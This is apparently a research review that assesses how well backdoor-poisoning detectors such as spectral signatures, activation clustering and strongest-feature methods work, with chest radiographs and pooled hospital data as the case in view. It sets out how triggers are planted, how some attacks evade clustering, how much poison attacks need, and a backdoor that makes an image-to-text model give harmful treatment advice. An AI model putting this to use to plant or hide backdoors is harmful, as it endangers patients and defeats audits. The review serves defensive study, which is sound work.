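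To estimate a feature's strength, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks for each experiment, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10. For every image, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a network's output on that image based on which training images the network saw. Each weight in the formula measures how much one training image raises the output on that image. A feature's strength is approximately the average weight of training images with the feature minus the average weight of those without it, using only the formulas for images that have the feature. If marked films raise the output on one another by 0.05 on average, and unmarked films raise the output on marked films by 0.001, the mark's strength is about 0.049.

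Finding the poison then means finding the p images that support one another most. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that this group is exactly the poisoned set if

δ > 2pC · ε^(1/2) · n^(1/4),

where n is the size of the dataset, ε is the mean squared error of the linear formulas and C is a constant. Unlike the separation lemma for spectral signatures, this guarantee puts no limit on how much clean activations vary. But the proof gives no value for C, so an auditor can't check the condition.

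The guarantee also doesn't cover the algorithm they ran. The exact search requires p and is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in general. Instead, they tried ten group sizes from 10 to 5,120. For each size, they started from 1,000 random groups and swapped images as long as the total improved. They gave high scores to images that often ended up in the final groups, then removed the top-scoring 10% (20% in one setting) and retrained.

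The table gives the attack success rate (%) for four of the eight settings. Inverse self-paced learning is a defence based on the assumption that poison does not improve accuracy on clean images.

| Attack and poisoning rate | No defence | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Relabelled images, 1.5% | 87.9 | 73.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Relabelled images, 5% | 99.2 | 95.9 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
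| Clean-label, pixels also altered, 5% | 58.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Clean-label, trigger only, 10% | 50.6 | 24.7 | 26.1 | 3.4 |

The new method kept the success rate below 4% in all eight settings. Inverse self-paced learning did slightly better in six of them but much worse in the last row, where its assumption should fail because the poisoned images are ordinary, correctly labelled pictures with a trigger added. SPECTRE left the success rate at 87.7% in the first row, although it had removed nearly all the poison in most of its own tests.

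The scores had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.96, so the method has to remove many clean images to catch the poisoned ones. At a poisoning rate of 1.5%, 750 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are poisoned, so removing 5,000 discards at least 4,250 clean images. Accuracy on clean test images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points across the settings.

The assumption failed in one setting. When 5% of the images were poisoned, a random half of the data contained enough of them for a model to learn the backdoor fully. Adding another poisoned image then had almost no effect, so the backdoor's strength was close to zero. Even a calculation that used the true list of poisoned images had an AUROC of 0.61. Using smaller subsets, with 30% of the data, raised the AUROC to 0.99. Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned, but a hospital auditor would not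 have that information.

Computing time is another obstacle. Training 100,000 networks took about a day on 16 graphics processors, each training three networks at a time, at roughly 40 seconds per network. If a radiograph model took an hour to train, training 100,000 of them in the same way would take about 87 days.

### Would the assumption hold for radiographs?

Khaddaj and colleagues tested no medical images. Whether their detector would rank a scanner's marker above a trigger probably depends on how much the model needs the marker to predict the label. If a poisoned film has a false label, the lungs are evidence against that label, so the model has to rely on the trigger. If a marked film shows a large, obvious pneumothorax, the model can predict the correct label from the lungs, and training on more marked films helps little. The detector could then rank the relabelled, poisoned films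 above those with the scanner's marker.

That ranking could reverse for a faint pneumothorax that the network detects poorly, especially if the attack is clean-label. The marker could then be the strongest feature, and the detector would remove the portable machine's films and leave the poisoned ones. I expect this problem is common in pooled data, where hospital markers can predict the diagnosis, though nobody in this literature seems to have measured it.

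Khaddaj and colleagues reply that a stronger natural feature would itself make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to target the planted one instead. There is evidence that natural features can be used as triggers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes "natural Trojans", which models acquire from shortcuts such as recognising cows by the grass behind them. An attacker can potentially exploit these like planted triggers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a natural trigger in a normally trained photograph classifier that needed only about a fifth as many changed pixels as a planted one. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) suggests that methods for detecting backdoors could also find shortcuts.

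This reply seems right about the danger, since a model that diagnoses pneumothorax from a "P" is unsafe whether the marker is routine or planted. But the remedy depends on which it is. If the marker is routine, the developer can crop it out or add the machine's other films to the training data, and deleting the 60 films would waste real cases. If someone planted it, everything else from the same source is suspect too.

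*EX-RAY* (2021) describes how to distinguish planted from natural backdoors in a trained model by comparing a trigger's features with those that separate the two classes. This may work where planted triggers differ from natural features. It can't work for the "P", because the trained model is the same whether the "P" was planted or occurred naturally.

### Backdoors planted by the trainer

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger impossibility result that is sometimes cited in this debate. A dishonest outside company hired to train a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find, even with access to the full model and training data. The proof covers certain simple types of network and relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that particular mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice.

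This proof doesn't settle the case of poisoned data, because the data in it isn't poisoned. The company trains on the customer's data as supplied and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. An attacker who can only alter films has no control over those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues say that data poisoning would likely not meet their definition of undetectable, citing spectral signatures as the reason.

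*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) analyses backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned data. If a model can learn the trigger rule from those labels through ordinary training, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. But to reconstruct the rule this way, the defender needs examples already sorted into triggered and untriggered, which a hospital searching for poison doesn't have.

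### Information that could break the tie

A hospital only needs a detector whose assumptions hold for its own films, not for every possible dataset. If it knows that none of its machines prints a "P", the marker is suspicious. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj, 2021) shows theoretically that, under certain assumptions, training a model to withstand small changes to its inputs can reveal that a training set contains a backdoor.

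In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) claim that any effective trigger attack is detectable, which appears to contradict the impossibility argument. They also criticise the strongest-feature method for its extra assumption and its running time. Their test checks whether new examples fit both a clean dataset and a suspect one, with 95% confidence for each. If the datasets are independent and the order of examples within each doesn't matter, a new example should fit both at least 90% of the time. A lower rate is evidence of tampering.

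However, their guarantee assumes that the data source was clean at some point, and that clean period supplies the outside information. A new scanner could also change how well examples fit, and the test alone would not identify the cause.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that someone planted the "P", and that an attack and routine practice would produce these files equally often. Analysing the files leaves the chance at 1%, but outside information can change it. The auditor then obtains the hospital's original films and finds no marker on them. If this finding is 99 times as likely after an attack as under routine practice, the chance of an attack rises to 50%.

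Checking the source is therefore the most useful step. Acquisition records can also help if they show that all 60 films came from one portable machine and that its films of other patients also have a "P". But these records must come from the hospital's own system, since someone who altered the dataset could also have altered its file headers.

An expert reading would not help with the "P", because a radiologist would agree with all 60 labels. If the marked films were instead normal but labelled "pneumothorax", the radiologist could tell that the labels were wrong. It would still take the hospital's records to determine whether someone falsified them or the labelling software misread that machine's reports.

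## Activation clustering and the first experiments on ordinary images

A hospital can't pull the original file for every image in a pooled collection, so an auditor needs a way to choose which images to check first. Spectral signatures rank images one by one. Activation clustering, also from 2018, splits each class into two clusters and tests whether one of them is poisoned, so it picks out a whole group at once. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues introduced it in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* and released the code in an open-source IBM toolbox.

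### From activations to two clusters

The auditor again starts by training a network on the whole suspect dataset and recording its activations for every training image. Chen and colleagues use only the last hidden layer, the one just before the scores, because this improved detection on handwritten digits. The remaining steps apply to each class separately:

1. Collect the activations of all images that share a label.
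2. Reduce each image's activations to ten numbers.
3. Split the images into two clusters.
4. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The second step reduces the number of dimensions, because distances become less informative as that number grows. With thousands of activations per image, an image's nearest and furthest neighbours can be almost equally far away. Chen and colleagues use independent component analysis, which looks for components that are as statistically independent of one another as possible. In their tests, this worked better than keeping the directions of greatest variance, and six, ten and fourteen components gave roughly equal results.

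The third step uses an algorithm called k-means. It starts with two provisional centres, assigns each image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until the assignments settle. The aim is to make the average squared distance between an image and its own centre as small as possible. If a split puts a share a of the class in one cluster, and the two centres are D apart, it lowers that average by

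a(1 − a)D².

In the analysis of spectral signatures, the same expression gives the variance that poison adds to a class. A small group is therefore harder to detect with either method than a large one at the same distance.

A rough calculation shows how much harder it is to separate the poison when there is less of it. Suppose the clean images form one bell-shaped group with a variance of 1 in every direction, and ignore any rescaling in the second step. Splitting this group through the middle lowers the average squared distance to the cluster centre by about 0.64. For splitting off the poison to lower it by more, the poison must be about 2.2 standard deviations from the clean average at 15% contamination, and about 4.7 at 3%. Below these distances, k-means will tend to cut the clean images in half and leave the poison inside one of the halves.

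### Deciding whether a cluster is poisoned

K-means returns two clusters for every class, poisoned or not. Chen and colleagues tried three rules for telling the difference.

Exclusionary reclassification trains a new network without the suspect cluster and then uses it to classify the images in that cluster. If they are triggered images with false labels, the new network should mostly recognise what they really show, because it has not learned to connect the trigger with the target class. The score is l/p, where l is the number of images that the new network assigns to their label in the dataset and p is the number it assigns to the most common other class. By default, the method treats a cluster with a score below 1 as poisoned.

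In one experiment, Chen and colleagues added a trigger to images of the digit 9 and labelled them 0. These poisoned images made up 15% of class 0, and k-means put 15% of the class in one cluster. A network trained without this cluster classified 90% of it as 9 and 1% as 0. The score was 1/90, or about 0.01, so the rule correctly identified the cluster as poisoned.

For the clean version of class 0, the new network gave 96% of the images in the excluded cluster their own label. That leaves at most about 4% for any other digit, so if the percentage is right, the score should be above 20, not the published 15.18. Several other published scores don't match their percentages either. The mismatches don't affect the verdicts, because every poisoned cluster scored 0.13 or less and every clean one scored 3.54 or more.

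Chen and colleagues concluded that this rule was the best of the three. However, it detects false labels, whatever their cause. If labelling software misread one hospital's reports, the resulting cluster could get the same low score as an attack. A clean-label attack could get a high score, because the poisoned images do look like their label. The rule also requires an extra training run for each cluster tested.

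Comparing the sizes of the clusters takes less computation. In the experiments, k-means almost always separated the poison from the clean images, so the smaller cluster's share of the class was close to the share that was poisoned. Clean classes usually split more evenly. An auditor who believes that no more than 20% of a class can be poisoned would therefore flag any cluster below that size. However, a size limit cannot distinguish some clean classes, which split as unevenly as 70/30, from a class of traffic signs with 30% poison, which split 71/29.

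The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. An image's score is its average distance to the images in the other cluster minus its average distance to the other images in its own cluster, divided by the larger of the two distances. If these distances are 5 and 4, the score is (5 − 4)/5 = 0.2. The score for the class is the average over all its images. A score near 0 means that the clusters overlap, and a score near 1 means that they are far apart. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 for calling a class poisoned.

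The table shows six of the ten classes on which they compared the rules.

| Class | Smaller cluster, poisoned | Smaller cluster, clean | Silhouette, poisoned | Silhouette, clean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Digit 0 | 15% | 47% | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Digit 2 | 15% | 43% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Digit 4 | 15% | 30% | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Digits 7, 8 and 9 merged | 15% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Speed-limit signs | 15% | 37% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
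| Warning signs | 29% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Some poisoned classes had lower silhouette scores than some clean ones, so no threshold on the score gets every class right. Chen and colleagues write that classes consistently scored higher with poison than without it, but the warning signs scored 0.09 in both cases. This class was the most varied of the ten because it contained many kinds of sign and received poison from two other classes. K-means still separated all of its poison, but an auditor who relied on the silhouette score would have dismissed the poisoned cluster.

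The suggested threshold is still used despite these results. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), a study of defences on compressed models, flags a class only if its silhouette score exceeds 0.15 and its smaller cluster is a significant minority. That threshold would have missed at least three of the ten poisoned classes from 2018.

Chen and colleagues also suggest that a person look at the clusters before deleting anything. They make a mosaic of small copies of the images, or average all the images in a cluster. In their mosaic for the speed-limit class, the poisoned cluster clearly consists of stop signs with a yellow note stuck on them. Averaging could also help with radiographs, since a mark in a fixed position stays visible while the anatomy blurs, but a scanner's lettering would stay visible too.

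### The results from 2018

The first tests of clustering used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The trigger was a pattern of inverted pixels in one corner of the image. With 10% poison, clustering sorted 99.97% of images correctly into poisoned and clean. Calling every image clean would be about 90% accurate, so accuracy means little here. The F1 score, which combines precision with the true-positive rate and is 100% only if both are perfect, was 99.96%. Results at 15% and 33% poison were nearly identical.

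Clustering the raw pixels gave an F1 score of only 15.8% at 10% poison and 86.4% at 33%. As with spectral signatures, poison was much easier to detect from the network's activations than from the images themselves.

On LISA, a collection of traffic sign images taken from dashboard video, clustering found all the poison with no false alarms at 15% and 33% contamination. Chen and colleagues could not test lower levels because the attack failed when 10% or less of the target class was poisoned. A test on film reviews, with 10% of the negative class poisoned, also gave a perfect score.

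They then repaired a digit classifier trained on data that was 33% poisoned by giving the poisoned images their true labels and training it further. This took 14 passes through the relabelled images, compared with 80 passes through the whole dataset to train from scratch. The error rate for each digit, measured on clean and triggered images together, fell from 31–35% to at most 1.6%.

Tran, Li and Mądry tested the spectral method on CIFAR-10 in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, which they call 5% and 10% poison. The trigger was a single pixel or a small X or L shape. The table gives three of their eight main settings. The last column shows how often a network trained only on clean data mislabels triggered images as the target class.

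| Target class | Poisoned images added | Left after removal | Attack success before | Attack success after retraining | Clean network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bird | 250 | 57 | 74.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 7 | 89.8% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 24 | 83.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 0 | 92.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Deer | 250 | 0 | 99.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Deer | 500 | 0 | 99.9% | 1.6% | 1.0% |

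In all eight settings, retraining brought the attack success rate to within one percentage point of the clean network's rate, and accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

The method could work even when some poisoned images remained. In the first row, 57 stayed in the training set, but they were too few to plant the backdoor again. The results also fit the idea that a network has to learn a backdoor before it can be detected in the network's activations, and a half-learned backdoor may be harder to find than a fully working one. With 250 poisoned images, the method left poison behind in the four attacks that succeeded less than 90% of the time, and removed every poisoned image in the other four.

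These results were encouraging for simple attacks that combined false labels with a visible or nearly visible trigger on images of about 30 by 30 pixels. The classes were large and each image had only one label, whereas a chest film can have several findings.

### Merged digits and merged hospitals

Both groups saw that a varied class might cause problems, and they deliberately built such classes. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and added poisoned 6s, or a mixture of poisoned 4s, 5s and 6s. They also used the merged digits as a source of poison for class 0, and added poisoned stop signs and speed-limit signs to the warning signs. In every test, the clusters separated poisoned images from clean ones rather than one kind of digit or sign from another. The lowest F1 score was 99.68%.

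Tran and colleagues also reversed the "pets" test described earlier by adding poisoned pets to the class of cars. At most 6 poisoned images remained in that class. After retraining, none of the attacks on either class succeeded more than 0.3% of the time.

Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a poisoned 6 still looks like a 6, and the network must tell real 6s from real 7s to classify clean images correctly. The activations for a poisoned 6 should therefore stay fairly close to those for real 6s and away from those for the target class. By contrast, 7s, 8s and 9s all have the same label, so the network never has to learn the difference between them. A plot of the activations supported this explanation. The poisoned 4s, 5s and 6s lay near the genuine ones, while the 7s, 8s and 9s were much less well separated.

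This explanation is plausible for handwritten digits, but it shows why digits are a poor substitute for a disease class drawn from several hospitals. A network that puts 7s, 8s and 9s in a single class doesn't need to tell them apart, but knowing which hospital a film came from often helps a network predict the label.

Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 films, none of them poisoned. Hospital A treats emergencies, and 800 of its films show a pneumothorax, compared with 100 of hospital B's. The rest are labelled "no finding". A network that could recognise only the hospital would be right 85% of the time if it answered "pneumothorax" for every film from A and "no finding" for every film from B. Training is therefore likely to make the network sensitive to which hospital a film came from.

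The "no finding" class now has 200 films from A and 900 from B. If the activations split by hospital, the smaller cluster holds 18% of the class, about the size of the poisoned clusters in the 2018 tests. Exclusionary reclassification could then wrongly flag the healthy films from A as poisoned. Once the auditor removes those 200 films, every remaining film from A shows a pneumothorax, so a new network can label all of A's films "pneumothorax" without making any training errors on them. It may then classify the 200 excluded films as "pneumothorax" too. That would give them a score below 1, which marks them as poisoned, and deleting them would strengthen the shortcut.

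Differences between hospital scanners can also make clustering miss real poison. In the earlier invented class of 400 films, 76 came from a hospital whose scanner shifted their activations by 7, and 20 poisoned films lay about 11 from the clean average. Splitting off the hospital's films lowers the average squared distance from films to their cluster centres by about 7.4, compared with only 5.7 for splitting off the poison. K-means would therefore separate the hospital's films and leave the poison among the others. Choosing the better decision rule would not help, since neither cluster isolates the poison.

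Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires poisoned images to differ from clean images much more than clean images differ from one another. Neither paper tested whether hospital data meets this condition.

### Attacks that did not separate

The explanation based on the source class also depends on false labels, so activation clustering might fail against a clean-label attack. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) tested one in which the poisoned images have correct labels and show no visible trigger. They trained a classifier for each of ten pairs of ImageNet categories, using 800 clean images per category and 100 poisoned images in the target class. The classifiers were 98.2% accurate on ordinary images, but adding the trigger reduced their accuracy on the source category to 43.7%.

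Saha and colleagues then gave spectral signatures an advantage by specifying which class was poisoned. The method removed 135 of the 900 images in that class. It caught none of the 100 poisoned images in eight of the ten pairs, and 55 and 8 in the other two. Removing 135 images at random would have caught about 15 per pair, so the method did worse than random removal in nine of the ten pairs. In those pairs, its score must have ranked the poisoned images below many clean ones.

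Saha and colleagues attribute this to the lack of separation between poisoned images and the rest of the target class. Their training procedure may also have contributed. They retrained only the final layer of a network already trained on other images, so training could not amplify the trace of the attack in the earlier layers. Developers of medical models often start from a pretrained network too, although many retrain more of it.

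Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* that an attacker who controls only the data can get around activation clustering. Chen and colleagues had written in 2018 that they saw no obvious way to do this. Both methods rely on what the 2022 paper calls latent separability, the assumption that poisoned images separate from clean ones in the activations. Qi, Xie and colleagues compared six existing attacks with two they designed to break this assumption. Each attack used 150 poisoned images labelled with the target class in CIFAR-10, or about 3% of a class of the usual size.

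The table gives the share of those images that each defence removed, averaged over three runs. The silhouette scores here compare the actual poisoned and clean images, so they measure how separate the two groups were, whether or not a defence found them.

| Attack | Silhouette | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Patch | 0.47 | 98.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
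| Faint overlay | 0.26 | 53.8% | 0.0% | 96.4% |
| Trigger varies by image (ISSBA) | 0.39 | 63.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Trigger varies by image (Dynamic) | 0.44 | 87.8% | 30.6% | 99.8% |
| Clean-label | 0.40 | 94.4% | 33.3% | 100.0% |
| Works on one source class | 0.29 | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100.0% |
| New attack, overlay | 0.11 | 13.3% | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| New attack, patch | 0.09 | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Latent separability failed only in the last two rows. The two new attacks still succeeded at least 62% and 93% of the time, respectively, after retraining with any of these three defences.

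Activation clustering also did badly on most of the older attacks, even though their poison was fairly separate from the clean data. It removed no poison in two of them, with silhouette scores of 0.26 and 0.39, while SPECTRE removed nearly all the poison from the same datasets. The low contamination probably explains part of this, since splitting off 3% of a class does little to reduce the k-means error. Qi and colleagues report only averages, but the three results near 33% look as if clustering succeeded in one run out of three and found nothing in the others. This can easily happen because the method accepts or rejects whole clusters.

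The share of poison removed was also a poor predictor of whether an attack would still work after retraining, as Le and colleagues later found for computer code. Spectral signatures removed about 63% of the poison from both the ISSBA attack and the attack on one source class, but after retraining the ISSBA attack succeeded 1.1% of the time and the other 96.4%.

The new attacks became easier to detect as the number of poisoned images approached 1,000. Qi and colleagues also still found some difference between the poisoned and clean images when they used the true list of poisoned images to draw the best possible boundary between them. The existing defences could not find that boundary without the list.

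Activation clustering can also make clean data look poisoned. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues searched ordinary ImageNet models from the internet for natural triggers, which nobody had planted. For each label, they clustered the activations of a clean set of images and of a set that also contained triggered ones. The silhouette scores of the two kinds of set overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than sets with triggered images. A high silhouette score can therefore arise without any triggered images, and this is the error an auditor of pooled hospital data has most reason to fear. The experiment didn't use poisoned training data, so it doesn't measure how often clustering misses a planted backdoor.

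More recent tests report further failures, though two of them did not involve imaging. *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025) found no distinct clusters of clean and poisoned examples in sensor data. *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) examined network traffic records and counted clustering as a failure because the silhouette score was highest for three clusters (0.73) rather than two (0.62). But 0.62 is far above the 2018 threshold, so the original rule would have raised an alarm, and the result of such a test depends partly on which rule the testers apply. Tamang tested clustering on CIFAR-10 with a size limit of 35%. It flagged no poisoned images when they made up half of the target class, and it flagged clean images in two of five runs without any poison.

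## Experiments with poisoned medical images

The early tests of both detection methods used handwritten digits, traffic signs and small photographs. Researchers have also poisoned medical images, but usually to show that a new attack works, and few then searched the training data for the poison. Their experiments still matter for detection because an attack that needs less poison leaves a smaller group of poisoned images for a detector to find.

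### How well the attacks worked

In *FIBA*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021) attacked three kinds of medical model with the same type of trigger. The trigger mixes a little of an everyday photograph into the medical image. This changes the strength of the image's broad patterns of light and dark but not their position, so organs and lesions stay where they were, and the change is hard to see.

The first attack targeted a skin-lesion classifier and used a collection of 25,331 photographs. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the model assigned 99.5% of images containing the trigger to the target class, actinic keratosis (a precancerous patch of skin). Its accuracy on unaltered images was 85.4%, compared with 86.2% for a model trained on clean data. The second model outlined kidney tumours in CT scans from 210 cases, and the attack aimed to make it label tumour as healthy kidney. With 30%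 of the training data poisoned, this worked for 71.4% of tumour pixels. The third model drew boxes around artefacts in endoscopy video. Even with 20% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded on only 16.6% of the boxes, so a high success rate against a classifier is poor evidence that an attack will work as well against models that outline or locate things.

These attackers also had more control than someone who slips files into a dataset. Feng and colleagues set the share of poisoned images in every training batch and added an equal share of correctly labelled images mixed with other photographs. These extra images reduced how often other photographs set off the backdoor from 83.1% to 7.2% of the time. An attacker who could change only the dataset would have to alter about a fifth of it to copy the skin-lesion experiment.

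A CT scanner measures how strongly the body absorbs X-rays from many angles, and software reconstructs an image from these measurements. In *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues put the trigger into the measurements, before reconstruction. Their data came from 104 people with COVID-19 and 56 without it, all scanned at one imaging centre in Iran. With a purpose-built trigger, the model gave the attacker's chosen diagnosis for 98.4% of triggered images, and the reconstructed images stayed close to the originals. With a white square as the trigger, the figure was 98.1%, but the reconstructed images had obvious noise.

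Yang and colleagues don't report a poisoning rate, so their results can't help establish how much poisoned data an attack needs. They also split the data by image, not by patient, so near-identical slices from one person could appear in both the training and test sets. This may have made the results look better than they would on new patients.

An auditor who compared a suspect film with the hospital's original would find a mark that someone pasted on after export, but would miss this trigger because the original already contains it.

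Some triggers use features that medical images already have. *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks* (Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars, 2026) tested one that makes a uniform, invisible change to the black background of brain MRI slices. It succeeded every time on three network designs. However, the experiments left out normalisation, a common preparation step that rescales an image's brightness and can erase this trigger. A second trigger, which slightly distorted the whole slice, succeeded 96% of the time.

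Their third experiment used pen marks that clinicians had drawn on patients' skin. The researchers found 335 marked photographs in a public skin-lesion collection, 294 of them benign and 41 malignant, and labelled them all malignant without altering the images. The trained model classified lesions with pen marks as malignant, with an attack success rate of 96%. Flipping labels was enough to plant a backdoor because the trigger was already in the images.

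Nikulins and colleagues conclude that poisoning "as little as 10%" of the data is enough. In the pen-mark experiment, the marked photographs made up 10% of the malignant class but only 5% of the 6,700 images. The researchers tried only one level of poisoning for each trigger, so a smaller amount might have worked too.

*BadToken* (2025) describes an attack on a model that writes text about images. The attack aimed to make the model add harmful treatment advice to its description when an X-ray contained the trigger, the "L" that commonly marks the left side. The experiment used 2,000 chest X-rays, plus 50 for testing. The attack succeeded 98% of the time with the trigger, and the model also gave the harmful advice for one clean image. Because an "L" is routine on real X-rays, an ordinary image could activate such a backdoor by accident, and an auditor would have no reason to question the marker.

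Other new models learn from pairs of images and text, and classify an image by comparing it with a short description of each diagnosis. A hospital can adapt such a model with little computation by training only a prompt, a string of numbers placed before each description, and leaving the rest unchanged. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) attacked four of these models on six collections of chest X-rays and tissue images. They used 32 training images per class and poisoned 5%, which would be about three images in a two-class task. Attack success ranged from 82% to 100% across twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with 15% to 100% for an older attack that used a fixed patch.

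This result doesn't show that three bad files in a hospital's dataset would have the same effect, because here the attacker trains the prompt and the trigger together and then hands over the finished prompt. The user's own images may all be clean, in which case searching them would find nothing. Backdoored prompts can also work on other models. Prompts made for MedCLIP, a chest X-ray model, stayed almost fully effective on BioMedCLIP, but prompts made for BioMedCLIP transferred much less well to MedCLIP.

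### The claim that 100 to 500 samples are enough

Abtahi and colleagues write that attackers can compromise medical AI with 100 to 500 poisoned samples, whatever the size of the dataset. If this is right, pooling more collections would not weaken an attack and would make it harder to detect, since both detection methods get weaker as the proportion of poisoned samples falls.

The paper cites five works for the claim, three of them about language models. The part about dataset size comes from one of these three, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (fragments of words). They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish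 after the phrase, although these documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents, so this experiment doesn't support the lower end of the range even for text.

The other two works are *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018) and *BadNets* (2019). Abtahi and colleagues cite *BadNets* for the claim that an attack on an image model needs roughly 200 to 400 poisoned images, whether the model trains on 10,000 images or a million. Their table of evidence lists the test conditions as variants of CIFAR and ImageNet, with "some medical imaging datasets". A separate row covers vision transformers, a newer type of image model, and cites the 2018 work, which predates that type of model. The table also refers to further studies in a supplement, but the imaging claim in the main text is based on these two works.

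It is unclear whether the language-model result holds for images. In their main comparison, Souly and colleagues increased the model size and the amount of data together. They suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution of the poisoned ones. A developer who adds another X-ray collection often keeps the same network, so this offset might be missing. However, Souly and colleagues also halved and doubled the amount of text for two of their models without changing the model's size, and the number of poisoned documents still determined the outcome. The same was true when they varied the amount of clean data used to fine-tune (further train) an existing model.

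The trigger may be a more serious difference. An attacker poisoning text can choose a phrase that never occurs in ordinary text, but ordinary radiographs contain lettering, black boxes and bright markers that could resemble a trigger. A clean, correctly labelled film with a similar feature trains the model against the backdoor. Larger datasets contain more of these films, so the attacker might need more poisoned images to outweigh them, though an unusual enough trigger would avoid the problem.

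Abtahi and colleagues argue that the number of poisoned samples matters because training repeats each one. Over three to five passes through the data, 250 poisoned samples provide 750 to 1,250 exposures to the trigger, which they consider enough regardless of the clean data. But training also repeats each clean image three to five times, so the ratio of poisoned to clean exposures stays the same.

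Counts from some experiments can be compared with the claim. One experiment, by Tamang, used PneumoniaMNIST, a collection of chest X-rays reduced to 28 by 28 pixels. The figures for the pen marks assume that the training set, which held 70% of the photographs, also held 70% of the relabelled ones.

| Experiment | Training images | Poisoned images | Attack success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tamang, chest X-rays | 4,708 | 47 | 98.9% |
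| Nikulins and colleagues, pen marks | 4,690 | about 206 | 96% |
| Tamang, CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 500 | 91.7% |

The attack in the first row succeeded with fewer than 100 poisoned images. The third row had about ten times as much data and ten times as many poisoned images, with a slightly lower success rate, so the results are at least as consistent with attacks needing a fixed share of poisoned images as with their needing a fixed number. They can't settle the question, because the images and labels also differed. None of these medical experiments ran a proper test, which would keep the number of poisoned images fixed and add clean ones. The 2018 attack on traffic signs failed when poisoned images made up 10% or less of the target class, which suggests that no single number applies to every attack.

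A few hundred images is a reasonable planning figure for a dataset of several thousand to several tens of thousands, but applying it to a million radiographs means extrapolating from results on text.

The same paper estimates that hospitals would typically take 6 to 12 months to notice an attack, and sometimes years. These estimates, like the paper's eight attack scenarios, come from expert judgement, not measurement. The radiology scenario has a "medium" confidence rating, which the paper defines as support from analogous studies in related fields.

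### Both methods on chest X-rays

Tamang tested spectral signatures and activation clustering in a single-author preprint from September 2026. Feng, Yang, Nikulins, Khan and their colleagues did not test either method.

Tamang's experiment used CIFAR-10 and PneumoniaMNIST, a set of X-rays labelled "normal" or "pneumonia". The trigger was a white square of 3 by 3 pixels near a corner. Each poisoned X-ray was a pneumonia image with the square added and the label changed to "normal", the target class. Tamang poisoned 0%, 1%, 5% or 10% of each dataset and trained a small residual network (a scaled-down version of a standard image classifier) five times at each rate, from different random starting points, for a total of 40 runs.

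The spectral score was each image's percentile rank within its class. Activation clustering flagged the smaller of a class's two clusters if it held at most 35% of the class. A fused score weighted the rank and the flag equally. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Dataset and poisoning rate | Attack success | Spectral AUROC | Clustering true-positive rate | Fused AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
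| PneumoniaMNIST, 1% | 98.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 5% | 99.9% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 10% | 100.0% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0.0% | 0.545 |

The X-ray results are very good, and clustering raised no false alarms on the clean X-rays in any of the five runs, but the test was easy. On a film 2,800 pixels wide, a square of the same relative size would be 300 pixels across. A radiologist would see it at once, and a simple program that searched for bright squares would find it. Reducing films to 28 by 28 pixels also removes much of the fine texture that a network might use to tell one scanner from another.

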